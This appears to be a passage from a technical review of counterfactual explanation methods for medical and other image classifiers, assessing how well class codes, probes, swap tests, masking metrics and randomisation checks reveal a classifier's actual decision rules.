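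For the classifier that needs both features, the opacity has a necessity of 100% in the 200 example X-rays. Its sufficiency is 18%, because only 18 of the 100 images without an opacity have a mark. This gap shows that the opacity's effect on the classifier depends on something else. But in Alipour and colleagues' method, other attributes may change along with the intended one, which they regard as a way to keep the images realistic. If adding an opacity often added a mark too, the sufficiency would be much too high.

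### Relevant subspaces inside the classifier

All these methods rely on a generator, which can add features of its own. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* by searching the classifier's activations, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes for an image.

Let a be the list of activations and r a list of the same length that describes how strongly the output responds to each one. Chormai and colleagues call r the context vector and calculate it with an existing attribution method. With the simplest such method, r is the gradient of the output. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length one, the relevance of the subspace they span is

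R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀr)

A direction is relevant only if the image activates it and the output responds to it. For a linear classifier with weights w, r is w, and every direction perpendicular to w has zero relevance. This addresses a problem in ICAM, whose class code can change in many ways that don't affect the score.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the subspace with the highest average relevance. The solution is the set of eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

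E[a rᵀ + r aᵀ]

so it needs no training by trial and error. Replacing r with a gives ordinary principal component analysis without centring, which finds the directions where activations are large, whether or not the classifier responds to them.

A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the activations into several subspaces. It favours subspaces that are highly relevant to some images and balances the total relevance across the subspaces. For a network that recognises basketball scenes, four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball.

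Chormai and colleagues tested the methods on 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They covered patches of each image in the explanation's order of relevance and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. Lower scores are better. On a standard network, VGG16, one PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 5.97 for all the activations, 7.92 for one direction from ordinary principal component analysis and 9.28 for a random direction. With four subspaces, DRSA scored 2.81, while the same method without the classifier's response scored 3.20. On a newer network, NFNet, both four-subspace versions scored 1.96.

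These methods take their features from the classifier's own computation, so the features are directly connected to its rules. But the user needs access to the classifier's inner layers. The methods also produce saliency maps, which can show that the lungs matter but not what the lungs would have to look like for the classifier's answer to change.

### LeapFactual: removing class information and putting it back

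Recent methods try to produce such images without losing the connection to the classifier. *LeapFactual*, by Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), comes closest to separating a class part from an individual part. It uses flow matching, which trains a network to move points gradually from one distribution to another.

Cao and colleagues begin with a pretrained generator and the latent code z₁ of a real image, to which the classifier assigns the class c. They draw a vector z₀ from a standard Gaussian and pick a point between the two,

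z = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

with a little added noise. The network receives z, t and c, and learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀. Following its predictions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns a Gaussian vector into the code of an image in class c. Following them backwards turns an image's code into a Gaussian vector.

If the network learned this perfectly, it would map the codes of every class to the same Gaussian distribution. The vector z₀ would then contain no information about the class, so I(z₀; c) = 0. This is the requirement for an individual code, except that c is the classifier's prediction instead of the true label. LeapFactual doesn't need the adversary that CSVAE and ICAM use to try to meet this requirement.

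To explain an image, the method moves backwards to remove some of the information about its current class, then forwards to add information about the target class. It repeats these small steps until the classifier's prediction changes. An optional final stage moves the image further into the target class. The method only needs the classifier's predictions, so a person could take the classifier's place.

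Independence doesn't guarantee that the rest of the image stays the same. A network could match every thin 4 with a thick 9 and still produce the right distributions. Cao and colleagues therefore measured the shapes of altered digits on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST made for measuring digit shape. They compared their method with one that uses gradients to search the latent space and one that trains a generator on the classifier's output. The last three rows give the average relative change in each property, so lower is better.

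| | Gradient search | Generator trained on the classifier's output | LeapFactual | LeapFactual with the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended class reached | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Change in area | 0.248 | 0.256 | 0.167 | 0.230 |
| Change in length | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.213 | 0.273 |
| Change in thickness | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.090 |

LeapFactual reached the intended class more often while changing the digit less. Some change is unavoidable, since a 1 can't become an 8 without gaining area.

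Cao and colleagues want the final stage, unlike the earlier ones, to carry images past the classifier's boundary to the true boundary between the classes. In a test on galaxy photographs, a classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. Adding a full set of ordinary counterfactuals to its training data lowered this to 79.7%, while adding those from the final stage raised it to 82.4%. The final stage helps to improve a classifier, but images that have moved towards the true boundary are less informative about where the original classifier's boundary lies.

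LeapFactual also has a weakness found in class association embedding. When either method changes an image to the other class, features that usually occur together, such as the opacity and the mark, may change together.

### Crossing the classifier's own boundary

The method that Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) present in *Looking in the Mirror*, called Mirror-CFE, changes only what affects the score. It takes the features z that the classifier computes just before its final layer. There, the boundary between two classes is flat and has the equation w · z + b = 0, where w and b are the differences between the two classes' weights and constants. Mirror-CFE moves the features straight towards the boundary and out the other side:

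z(k) = z − 2k · (w · z + b) w / ‖w‖²

(The paper's version omits one division by the length of w.) The score becomes (1 − 2k)(w · z + b), so the features reach the boundary at k = 0.5 and their mirror image at k = 1, where the probabilities of the two classes are swapped. Because the movement is parallel to w, it leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged, which ICAM's random class codes do not guarantee.

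A generator must still turn z(k) into a picture. Chowdhury and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and train the generator so that the classifier gives the picture the same probabilities as it gives z(k). The features lack fine detail, so additional connections bring it in from the classifier's earlier layers. A mask limits the changes to regions that matter for the two classes.

An early version of the method also penalised the distance between the new picture and the original. This led the generator to add invisible noise that changed the classifier's prediction. A "triangulation loss" replaced the penalty. It keeps the ratios of distances between pictures close to the ratios between their features.

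They tested Mirror-CFE on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and microscope images of blood cells. To detect invisible noise, they blurred each generated picture and classified it again. On the digits, 99% of Mirror-CFE's pictures still had the intended class after blurring, compared with 79% for C3LT, the best earlier method.

However, the blur test is not reliable. Mirror-CFE also scored 99% on clothing and blood cells for pictures taken just after the classifier's answer changed. Yet among their own examples of such pictures, Chowdhury and colleagues judged the blood cell picture and two of the three clothing pictures to be adversarial. Visible changes appeared only as k approached 1. The first picture past the classifier's boundary may therefore not show a person what changed, even though Mirror-CFE follows that boundary exactly in feature space.

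### Testing each direction on the real classifier

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) combines separate features with a check on the classifier itself. Its method, DiDAE, uses a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns any image into a vector z. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct the image from z, and a second code stores what z leaves out, such as pose and layout.

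The method also needs a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of which should represent one concept. It can come from labelled attributes, from the directions in which the vectors vary most, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector with a few active concepts. An edit changes the amount of one concept from its current value c_k to the highest or lowest value seen in real images, c′_k:

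z′ = z + (c′_k − c_k) v_k

To find out which concepts a classifier uses, Bender and colleagues first fit a linear approximation of it that relies on as few concepts as possible. For each concept, they calculate which edits should change the classifier's answer, generate the edited images, and run the real classifier on them. An edit counts as a verified flip if the classifier's answer changes and the foundation model confirms that the concept moved in the intended direction.

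They tested this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, whose training photographs they had selected so that water jets would serve as a shortcut. The approximation predicted that editing the water jet would change 444 answers. The real classifier changed its answer in 109 cases, and 92 passed the second check, enough to rank the water jet first. Another concept, automatically named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted changes but only 4 verified ones, so predictions from an approximation can be badly wrong about what the classifier uses.

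Bender and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut. They marked the water jet and two other concepts as irrelevant to the class, added edited images with their original labels to the training data, and trained the classifier further. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet, where a classifier that relied on water jets would have made its mistakes, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. This is better evidence about the classifier's rules than a changed answer alone, although the repair targeted three concepts at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one.

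In a classifier trained on ordinary photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars, the method found two shortcuts, graffiti and railway tracks. Other researchers had already reported the graffiti shortcut, but the tracks were a new finding.

DiDAE also partly addresses the objection about interactions. Changing a single concept within its normal range often can't change the classifier's answer, so the method can decrease one concept and increase another in the same edit. It doesn't search combinations of more than two concepts.

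One comparison used a classifier of blond hair in CelebA faces that had learned to rely on gender. Repairing it with DiDAE's images removed 35.5% of its errors on a balanced test set, compared with 23.4% for SCE, the strongest gradient-based method. DiDAE generated about 14 images per second and SCE about one every 50 seconds. SCE's repairs were better on simple artificial squares (90.6% against 77.0%). Bender and colleagues argue that LeapFactual can't separate concepts because it has only one direction of change per classifier, but they tested an older method of that type instead of LeapFactual itself.

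A verified flip shows that the intended concept changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that adding railway tracks often rearranged the whole scene, sometimes leaving no train car in the picture. In those images, the classifier may have responded to the missing car instead of the tracks.

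## Tests of whether the class code holds the classifier's rules

Unlike DiDAE, class association embedding does not try each feature on the target classifier, so the evidence that its class code holds the classifier's rules comes from tests its developers ran after training. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Active Globally Explainable Learning for Medical Images via Class Association Embedding*, ran the first tests on 1,000 retinal scans, with 250 each of normal retinas, drusen, neovascularisation and diabetic swelling. The classifier was a ResNet50 with 94.5% accuracy. In 2024, Xie and colleagues added tests on brain scans, chest X-rays and faces.

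### Reading the class from the code

For the probe in their 2024 paper, Xie and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They divided the codes into ten parts and tested each part with a forest trained on the other nine. Average accuracy was between 90.9% and 97.4%, depending on the dataset.

They also plotted the codes in two dimensions. The 2023 plot uses principal component analysis, which shows the two directions in which the codes vary most, and the 2024 plots use t-SNE. All the plots show the classes in separate groups, even for test images the model had not seen in training.

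These results support the claim that the code predicts the true label. This is expected, because the classification loss trains the code to determine the class of a swapped image. Neither the probe nor the plots use the target classifier.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons for caution about probes. A probe detects information that a network contains, whether or not the network uses it, and a probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In a small demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. A probe could still predict from the model's internal numbers whether a sentence was positive or negative, with better accuracy than chance, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it.

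The paper proposes running the same probe on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the difference between the two results. For a class code, the copy would be an untrained encoder that also outputs eight numbers. Xie and colleagues compared their code only with ICAM-reg's, which doesn't show how much of the accuracy an untrained encoder would have reached.

A probe that predicted the classifier's own answers would be more relevant. On the retinal scans, though, those answers differ from the true labels for only about 55 of the 1,000 images, and only on those images could we tell whether the class code matches the classifier's answers or the true labels.

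### Swapping codes

In one swap test, Xie and colleagues took the class code of each retinal scan that the ResNet50 had classified correctly and combined it with the individual codes of ten other correctly classified scans, chosen at random. The classifier assigned 94.31% of the resulting images to the class of the scan that supplied the class code.

The ten scans were random, so about a quarter probably already belonged to the donor's class and needed no change. Even if all of those succeeded, the success rate for the rest would be about 92.4%, so the result does not depend on the scans that needed no change.

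A second test swapped class codes only between scans of normal and diseased retinas. When a normal scan received a diseased scan's code, the classifier classified the result as the intended disease and subtype in 92.64% of cases. After the reverse swap, it classified the result as normal in 93.73% of cases. Success rates on the five datasets of 2024 ranged from 88.8% to 98.5%.

This strongly supports the output claim, that changing the class code changes the classifier's output. Because the backgrounds varied, it also shows that a code has much the same effect on different patients.

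But we would expect similar figures from a good generator and a code that holds the signs of each disease, even if the code had no connection with this classifier. If a generator drew perfect examples of every class, a classifier that labels about 94.5% of real images correctly would also assign the intended class to about 94.5% of the generated ones. The two directional results are only 1.9 and 0.8 percentage points below that.

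The images that the classifier gets wrong would be more informative. Sometimes it may mistake a retina with drusen for a normal one. If the class code from that scan contains what the classifier responds to, the classifier should usually classify other retinas given that code as normal too. If the code contained only typical signs of drusen, the classifier would classify them as having drusen. The ten-background test left out every misclassified scan. Even if the mistakes transferred, the code could also contain features that the classifier ignores.

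A changed answer also has several possible causes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's learned picture of what images look like, or an artefact of the search. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) defines fidelity as requiring that the change be plausible in practice and that the classifier respond strongly enough to change its answer. It adds that a change that keeps the image realistic and flips the answer may still not be a good explanation, because a search can exploit local quirks in the classifier's output that don't represent its broader behaviour.

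Class association embedding has some protection against such quirks because it moves towards the class code of a real image instead of searching for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output.

### Moving gradually through the class subspace

Real images supply only a limited number of class codes, so Xie and colleagues used SMOTE to test the space between them. SMOTE creates artificial data points by mixing existing ones from the same class. They made 2,000 new codes for each type of retina and combined them with an individual code to generate images. The classifier assigned the intended class to 93.44% of the images for normal retinas, 97.20% for neovascularisation, 94.11% for diabetic swelling and 97.58% for drusen.

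Mixed codes therefore work about as well as real ones, so the generator hasn't just memorised a response to each training code. But the 2024 description mentions only one individual code, so the test may be weak evidence of how mixed codes behave on other patients.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues also followed a straight line between the codes of two classes. The classifier's probability for the target class changed continuously along the line, always in the same direction.

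The continuity is nearly guaranteed, because generators and classifiers are normally continuous functions, and feeding one into the other gives a continuous result. The steady rise in probability is more informative, because if the probability had risen, fallen and risen again, the path would have passed through images that were ambiguous to the classifier. A steady rise is still compatible with many rules, since the opacity and the mark could fade in together.

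Steady output also does not show that the images in the middle are realistic. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) measured this problem in genetic data by comparing a straight line between two genotypes with a path through genotypes observed in a group of real people. Each path's score was the sum of the negative log probabilities of its points, so a higher score meant a less probable path. The straight line scored 41.7 and the other path 12.3. The researchers did not consider this difference enough reason to prefer the second path, and they also checked whether the improbable points affected the model's gradients. A similar comparison for class codes would show whether the classifier's steady output comes from images like those it was trained on.

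### Covering the important pixels

The main numerical comparison in the 2024 paper is of saliency maps made from the codes. For each test image, Xie and colleagues ranked the pixels by importance in the map. They covered the area around the top pixel with a 7 × 7 patch of random values, then continued down the ranking, recording the classifier's probability for the true class after each patch.

Let K be the number of images, N the number of patches, and F(x_{i,p}) the probability for image i after p patches. The average fall in probability after p patches is

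D(p) = (1/K) Σᵢ [F(x_{i,0}) − F(x_{i,p})]

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average of these falls, and the peak degradation (PD) is the largest of them:

AOPC = (1/N) Σₚ D(p),  PD = maxₚ D(p)

For example, suppose the probability for a single image starts at 0.9 and is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 after three successive patches. The falls from 0.9 are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so the AOPC is their mean, 0.53, and the PD is the largest, 0.7. Ranking the most influential pixels first raises the AOPC, but the PD doesn't depend on how soon the largest fall comes.

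Xie and colleagues compared their maps with those of nine other methods, including LAGAN, a generative method that masks key regions of an image. The table gives the best competing score in each case.

| Dataset | AOPC | Best other AOPC | PD | Best other PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.571 | 0.513 (LIME) | 0.708 | 0.682 (LIME) |
| Brain tumours, first set | 0.116 | 0.105 (LAGAN) | 0.182 | 0.153 (ICAM-reg) |
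| Brain tumours, second set | 0.605 | 0.584 (StylEx) | 0.689 | 0.681 (LIME) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.917 | 0.912 (LAGAN) | 0.968 | 0.963 (LAGAN) |
| Faces | 0.293 | 0.274 (LAGAN) | 0.422 | 0.419 (ICAM-reg) |

Class association embedding came first on every dataset by both measures, and that consistency is more impressive than any single lead. Some of the leads are tiny, and Xie and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between images. On the first set of brain tumours, even the best map lowered the probability by only 0.182 on average, so the classifier's answer probably stayed the same for most images.

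Masking has an advantage over probes and plots because it changes the image and measures how the target classifier responds. But a brain scan with squares of random noise is unlike the classifier's training images, and the noise itself may change the output. If noise makes the classifier more likely to predict disease, covering any part of a healthy scan will lower the probability of "healthy", and every map will appear to mark important regions.

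Xie and colleagues object that explanation methods that fill parts of an image with arbitrary values produce samples that no longer follow the real distribution, but this objection also applies to their own measure.

The ranking of the methods may be unfair even though every method faces the same kind of noise, because the amount of noise depends on the shape of the map. Ten neighbouring pixels in a row have overlapping patches that cover 112 pixels in total, whereas ten pixels far apart have separate patches that cover 490. A map with scattered peaks will therefore damage more of the image in the same number of steps, unless the program skips pixels that earlier patches have already covered.

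The insertion curve, a common alternative, works in the opposite direction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as starting from a baseline, such as a blurred image, and restoring the most important features first. If the map is good, the classifier's output should rise quickly. Using a blurred baseline avoids random noise, but a blurred scan with a sharp patch isn't realistic either.

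### Agreement with medical knowledge

The drusen codes lie between those of normal retinas and those of neovascularisation, which is medically plausible. They do so in both the 2023 plot and the later t-SNE plot, so t-SNE distortion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues also selected real scans whose codes lay along three lines leading out from the centre of the normal group. The lesions grew steadily along each line, although the scans came from different patients.

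This is good evidence that the code organises the signs of retinal disease sensibly, but it doesn't show that the ResNet50 uses those signs. The plot would look the same if the ResNet50 classified images by other features.

Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, shows how easily an explanation can produce plausible biology. Grundy trained a network to identify 33 tumour types from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy. He then ranked the genes by importance using gradient × input, an attribution method that multiplies each gene's activity by the output's sensitivity to it. Well-known markers of the tissue in which a tumour began, such as *KLK3* for prostate tissue, ranked high.

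The ranked genes also had 54 statistically significant associations with known gene signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random sets of genes with similar activity. This result alone does not prove that the explanation uncovered the classifier's reasoning.

But rankings from untrained networks also gave significant associations that fitted the right tissues, as did a ranking by average gene activity, which involves no network. The most active genes in a tissue tend to be its known markers, so almost any method that favours active genes will find them. Grundy concludes that such associations alone do not establish that an explanation reflects the classifier.

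A test on the classifier separated the rankings better. Replacing the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type lowered the trained network's classification margin (the lead of one class's score over the others) by 28.6 points when genes were ranked by gradient × input and by 29.3 when they were ranked by integrated gradients. The margin fell by 19.9 points with the ranking from an untrained network and by 17.1 with a ranking by average activity. Replacing random genes of similar activity lowered it by less than 1 point.

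The 19.9 is also relevant to the masking scores, because a ranking that used nothing the trained network had learned produced about two thirds of the effect. The masking comparison by Xie and colleagues includes no ranking from an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the AOPC of 0.917 reflects what the classifier learned.

An explanation's agreement with medical knowledge can count against it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that detected pneumonia from markers specific to each hospital. A faithful explanation of the second classifier would show the markers instead of the lungs.

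### Same labels, same code

There is a simple argument that these tests can't settle whether the code holds a classifier's rules. Let X be the training images, Y their true labels, and r the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the image pairs. The training procedure T then produces the encoders and the generator:

(E_c, E_s, G) = T(X, Y, r)

The target classifier doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the same images, labels and random choices produce the same class code for any two classifiers, even if they follow different rules. We therefore can't use the code to determine which classifier follows which rule. This argument applies whenever training uses only true labels, as the published experiments on class association embedding most likely did.

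The opacity classifier and the mark classifier show what this means for each test. Suppose the class code contains both the opacity and the mark, and the saliency map highlights both. Suppose also that the first five patches cover the opacity, the next five cover the mark, and each feature keeps its effect until it is completely covered.

| Test | Opacity classifier | Mark classifier |
|---|---|---|
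| Probe for the true label | 90% | 90% |
| Swap into a healthy image with neither feature | 90% | 90% |
| Path from neither feature to both | changes once, to "pneumonia" | changes once, to "pneumonia" |
| Peak degradation, image with both features | 1 | 1 |
| AOPC, image with both features | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Medical agreement | the opacity looks convincing | the opacity looks convincing |

Only AOPC separates the two classifiers. The mark classifier's prediction doesn't change until the tenth patch, and its low score is a sign that the map ranks the wrong feature first. Masking could therefore reveal a bad explanation, but only if someone explained both classifiers and compared the scores. A user with one classifier would have no way of knowing that the score should have been higher.

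He and Gori (2026) deliberately leave out the classifier in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*. They take images of healthy people and patients, separate the factors common to both groups from those specific to each, and swap only the specific factors. They present the absence of a classifier as a strength because it makes the resulting images less sensitive to a classifier's biases, such as its reliance on shortcuts. But an explanation has to be sensitive to those biases to show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut.

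A classifier and a label-trained code may learn different features from the same images, even if the classifier is accurate and both have the same correlations to learn from. Delzer and Bender point out that when several features predict the label, neural networks tend to use the simpler ones and not the more complex ones. A classifier could therefore rely on the mark alone while the code contains both features. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images wouldn't reveal this, because those images usually contain the same marks.

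A better reply is that the classifier can be used after the code has been learned. In the example, an investigator could train one probe to predict the opacity classifier's outputs from the class code and another to predict the mark classifier's outputs. Both probes would always be right, with the first giving weight only to the opacity entry and the second only to the mark entry. The code would then provide the features needed to describe either rule, but the rule itself would be in the probe. In a real code, though, the entries have no labels.

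Xie and colleagues also suggested a way to make the code depend on the classifier. When the target classifier disagrees with the intended class of a swapped image, users could add that image to the training data and retrain. The 2023 paper reports no experiment with this step, but the example shows why it might work.

Suppose users label the 200 X-rays with the mark classifier's answers. The opacity appears in 82 of the 100 images labelled "pneumonia" and 18 of the 100 labelled "healthy", so it still correlates with the label. They then add 64 swapped images with only an opacity, which the classifier calls healthy, and 64 with only a mark, which it calls pneumonia. Now 82 of the 164 "pneumonia" images have an opacity, and so do 82 of the 164 "healthy" ones. The mark still predicts the classifier's answer perfectly, but the opacity no longer predicts it at all, so nothing in the training pushes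 the opacity into the class code.

This requires some swapped images to contain one feature without the other. If every donor had both features or neither, the classifier's output would always match the intended class, so there would be nothing to add.

### Planting a rule

Researchers can test an explanation against a known rule by adding a feature that correlates with the label to the training images. They train a classifier on these images, confirm that it relies on the feature, and check whether the explanation reveals this.

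Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on several datasets in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. In one dataset, each image showed a square on a plain background. The class depended on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness was strongly correlated with it. In another, they put a copyright tag on photographs of faces and correlated its opacity with whether the person was smiling.

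A test with a planted rule must confirm that the classifier learned it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, recommends reporting the classifier's accuracy or checking its outputs in some other way. When two features predict the label equally well, ordinary accuracy can't show which one the classifier uses. Bender and colleagues therefore divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of class and planted feature, and averaged the accuracy over the groups. A classifier that follows only the planted feature gets two groups right and two wrong, for an average of 50%. Their classifiers scored 51.1% on the squares and 51.3% on the smiles, so they had learned the planted rule instead of the correct one.

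SCE generated the counterfactual images using the classifier's gradients and a diffusion model. For the original classifiers, it changed the background instead of the square, and the copyright tag instead of the smile. A "teacher" then judged whether the true feature had changed in each image, and images where it hadn't were added to the training data with their original labels. In most experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the planted correlation.

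After retraining, average group accuracy rose to 94.5% on the squares and 79.6% on the smiles. Counterfactuals for the retrained classifiers changed the square and the facial expression. Retraining had the same effect with real microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the original classifier had relied on follicle size and the retrained one responded to the cells inside the follicle.

This experiment tests the rule claim more directly than a swap test does. The explanation method and the type of image stayed the same while the classifier's rule changed, and the explanations changed with it. A class code trained on true labels could not have changed with the classifier's rule. The before-and-after pictures are examples and do not show how many counterfactuals changed each feature. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence because they depend on the images targeting the right weakness in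 the classifier. When a teacher accepted or rejected the images at random, performance fell to chance.

The results depended heavily on the explanation method. With ACE, another diffusion-based method, retraining worked almost as well on the smiles (79.4%) as it did with SCE, but it did not help on the squares (51.1%). With FastDiME, it worked better on the squares (88.1%) than on the smiles (60.6%). A method that works for one planted feature may therefore fail for another. Delzer and Bender later found this way of repairing classifiers the most consistently effective of those they compared, although both had helped to develop it.

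SCE has no class code, but two of the latent methods, DISSECT and DiDAE, found the shortcuts their developers had planted. Both use the target classifier to find or select their features. ICAM's test on simulated lesions differed because Bass and colleagues did not control which lesions the classifier used. Xie and colleagues report no test with a planted rule.

A fair test of whether a class code holds the classifier's rules would need a decoy, a second feature that correlates with the label but that the classifier ignores. Without a decoy, if researchers add a mark to most pneumonia images and the code contains the mark, it may do so only because the mark correlates with the label, whether or not the classifier uses it.

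Researchers could train one classifier on X-rays where marks appear at random, so it has to use the opacity, and another on X-rays where the mark is the only useful feature. They could then explain both classifiers on a third set, where the opacity and the mark both correlate with the label. A good explanation would show the opacity for the first classifier and the mark for the second. By the same-labels argument, a label-trained class code would show both features for both classifiers.

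### Randomising the classifier

A more drastic check destroys the classifier's rules altogether. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for saliency methods, with a simple example. For the function

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient has to change when the weights do. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or in a cascade through the network, and compared the new maps with the old ones. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the classifier learned.

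A companion check randomises the data. The researchers train the model on shuffled labels, and the explanation should again change.

Guided backpropagation was the saliency method that best matched the observed brain changes in Bass and colleagues' Alzheimer's comparison, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that it failed the test with random weights. A map can evidently match a disease's effects well while depending little on what the classifier has learned.

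The two checks would give opposite results for class association embedding. Shuffling the labels would change the class code, because features such as the opacity would no longer correlate with the labels. Randomising the target classifier would not change a label-trained class code, because the classifier isn't used in training. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* concludes more generally that an attribution that persists when the model is randomised reflects structure in the data. The attributions from its genotype method degraded towards chance under that test.

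The saliency maps would change if the user weighted them by the classifier's probabilities, but not if the user only subtracted the original image from one generated with another patient's class code.

Swap tests would fail with a randomised classifier, because its outputs would no longer follow the signs of disease. The published success rates therefore show that the trained ResNet50 responds to at least some of the features that the codes change, but not which ones.

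*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls passing the randomisation check necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and recommends several random runs in case two explanations are similar by chance. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), explanations that include random noise can score highly, because noise makes two maps differ. The same paper shows that when only the upper layers of a network are random, the lower ones still pass on much of their usual activity, so some similarity between the maps is legitimate. A class code that doesn't change at all when the classifier is randomised would still fail the check.

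Researchers have used the check mostly on saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it mainly for explanations that score features by importance and puts other types in brackets. Xie and colleagues did not run it in either paper.

### Comparing classifiers

Researchers can also compare explanations of several unmodified classifiers that do the same task. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) did this for three networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. The method uses a diffusion model, guided by the classifier, to change an image towards a class chosen by the user. When the target class was "granny smith", a type of apple, the images contained text for only one of the three networks.

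Earlier work had linked such stray features to the selection of the training photographs. The two networks without the text had first trained on a much larger collection, which may have weakened the shortcut, although the researchers say this needs further analysis. The comparison shows that an explanation can reveal a difference between classifiers that share the same list of classes. It doesn't prove that the text mattered to the first network. Proving that would require adding text to real photographs and checking the network's answers.

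Differences between explanations can also arise by chance. When Grundy retrained the gene network from different random starting points, the sets of marker genes had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, meaning that two sets shared an average of 23% of their combined genes. For two lists of ten, that would be three or four genes. Before attributing a difference to the classifiers' rules, researchers would need to know how much the explanations of one classifier vary from run to run.

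The order and meaning of a class code's eight numbers can also change each time someone trains the embedding, so comparing two embeddings number by number would be meaningless. Researchers could instead use each embedding to swap class codes within the same set of X-rays, then measure how often the swaps add or remove an opacity and how often they add or remove a mark. If one embedding belonged to the opacity classifier and the other to the mark classifier, and each held only its classifier's rule, swaps with the first would change only opacities and swaps with the second would change only marks.

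## The comparison in which ICAM-reg's attribute space failed

Xie and colleagues ran both the probe and the swap test on class association embedding and ICAM-reg. They regarded ICAM-reg as the method closest to their own because it was the only other one they knew of with a separate space for class codes. They concluded that it "does not learn the classification rules" in that space. On one dataset, a probe identified the class from ICAM-reg's codes almost every time, but swapping those codes rarely changed the target classifier's prediction.

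### The five datasets

The retinal scans and the chest X-rays come from the same published collection. The first set of brain scans is Br35H, from the data-sharing site Kaggle, and the second is from BraTS 2021, a tumour-mapping challenge. The faces, also from Kaggle, are sorted into women and men. Xie and colleagues used a ResNet50 as the target classifier, as in their other tests.

The paper lists the settings for class association embedding but not for ICAM-reg. ICAM-reg took longer to train than class association embedding on all five datasets, from 2.8 hours against 2.6 on the first set of brain scans to 27.3 hours against 17.5 on the retinal scans, so its poor results don't come from having less training time.

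### Reading the class from the codes

The probe was a random forest with the same parameters for both methods. The table shows its average accuracy on the codes of the test images, with the standard deviation over ten data splits. The "guessing" column shows the accuracy of always predicting the most common class.

| Dataset | Test images | Guessing | ICAM-reg | Class association embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
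| Retinal scans | 250 normal, 750 diseased | 25% | 59.6% ± 3.6 | 95.6% ± 1.2 |
| Brain tumours, first set | 300 normal, 300 tumour | 50% | 84.3% ± 4.0 | 97.0% ± 1.5 |
| Brain tumours, second set | 302 normal, 1,623 tumour | 84.3% | 95.8% ± 1.6 | 97.4% ± 1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 234 normal, 390 pneumonia | 62.5% | 88.6% ± 3.0 | 90.9% ± 2.5 |
| Faces | 5,841 women, 5,808 men | 50.1% | 88.0% ± 1.1 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |

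Chance accuracy on the retinal scans depends on the labels. If the labels were only normal and diseased, always answering "diseased" would be right 75% of the time. If they also named the disease, there would be four classes of 250 scans each, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The paper doesn't state which labels the probe used, but ICAM-reg's score of 59.6% suggests four classes. With two, a forest that had learned nothing would usually predict "diseased" and score close to 75%. The plots of the same codes also mark the three diseases separately, and in the label files that xrt11 describes, 0 stands for normal and other numbers for the abnormal classes. For the other medical datasets, Xie and colleagues name only one abnormal condition, so two classes are assumed in the table.

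Guessing among four classes would score 25%, and ICAM-reg scores more than twice that on the retinal scans. A code that separated normal from diseased scans perfectly, but held no information about the type of disease, would score 50%, because it would get all 250 normal scans right and, by guessing, a third of the 750 diseased ones.

Xie and colleagues don't report which labels they used to train ICAM-reg. Bass and colleagues built it for two classes and wrote that nobody had yet tested it on datasets with more. If Xie and colleagues trained it only on "normal" and "abnormal", training would have done little to make it distinguish the three diseases, and much of the 36-point gap could come from the labels.

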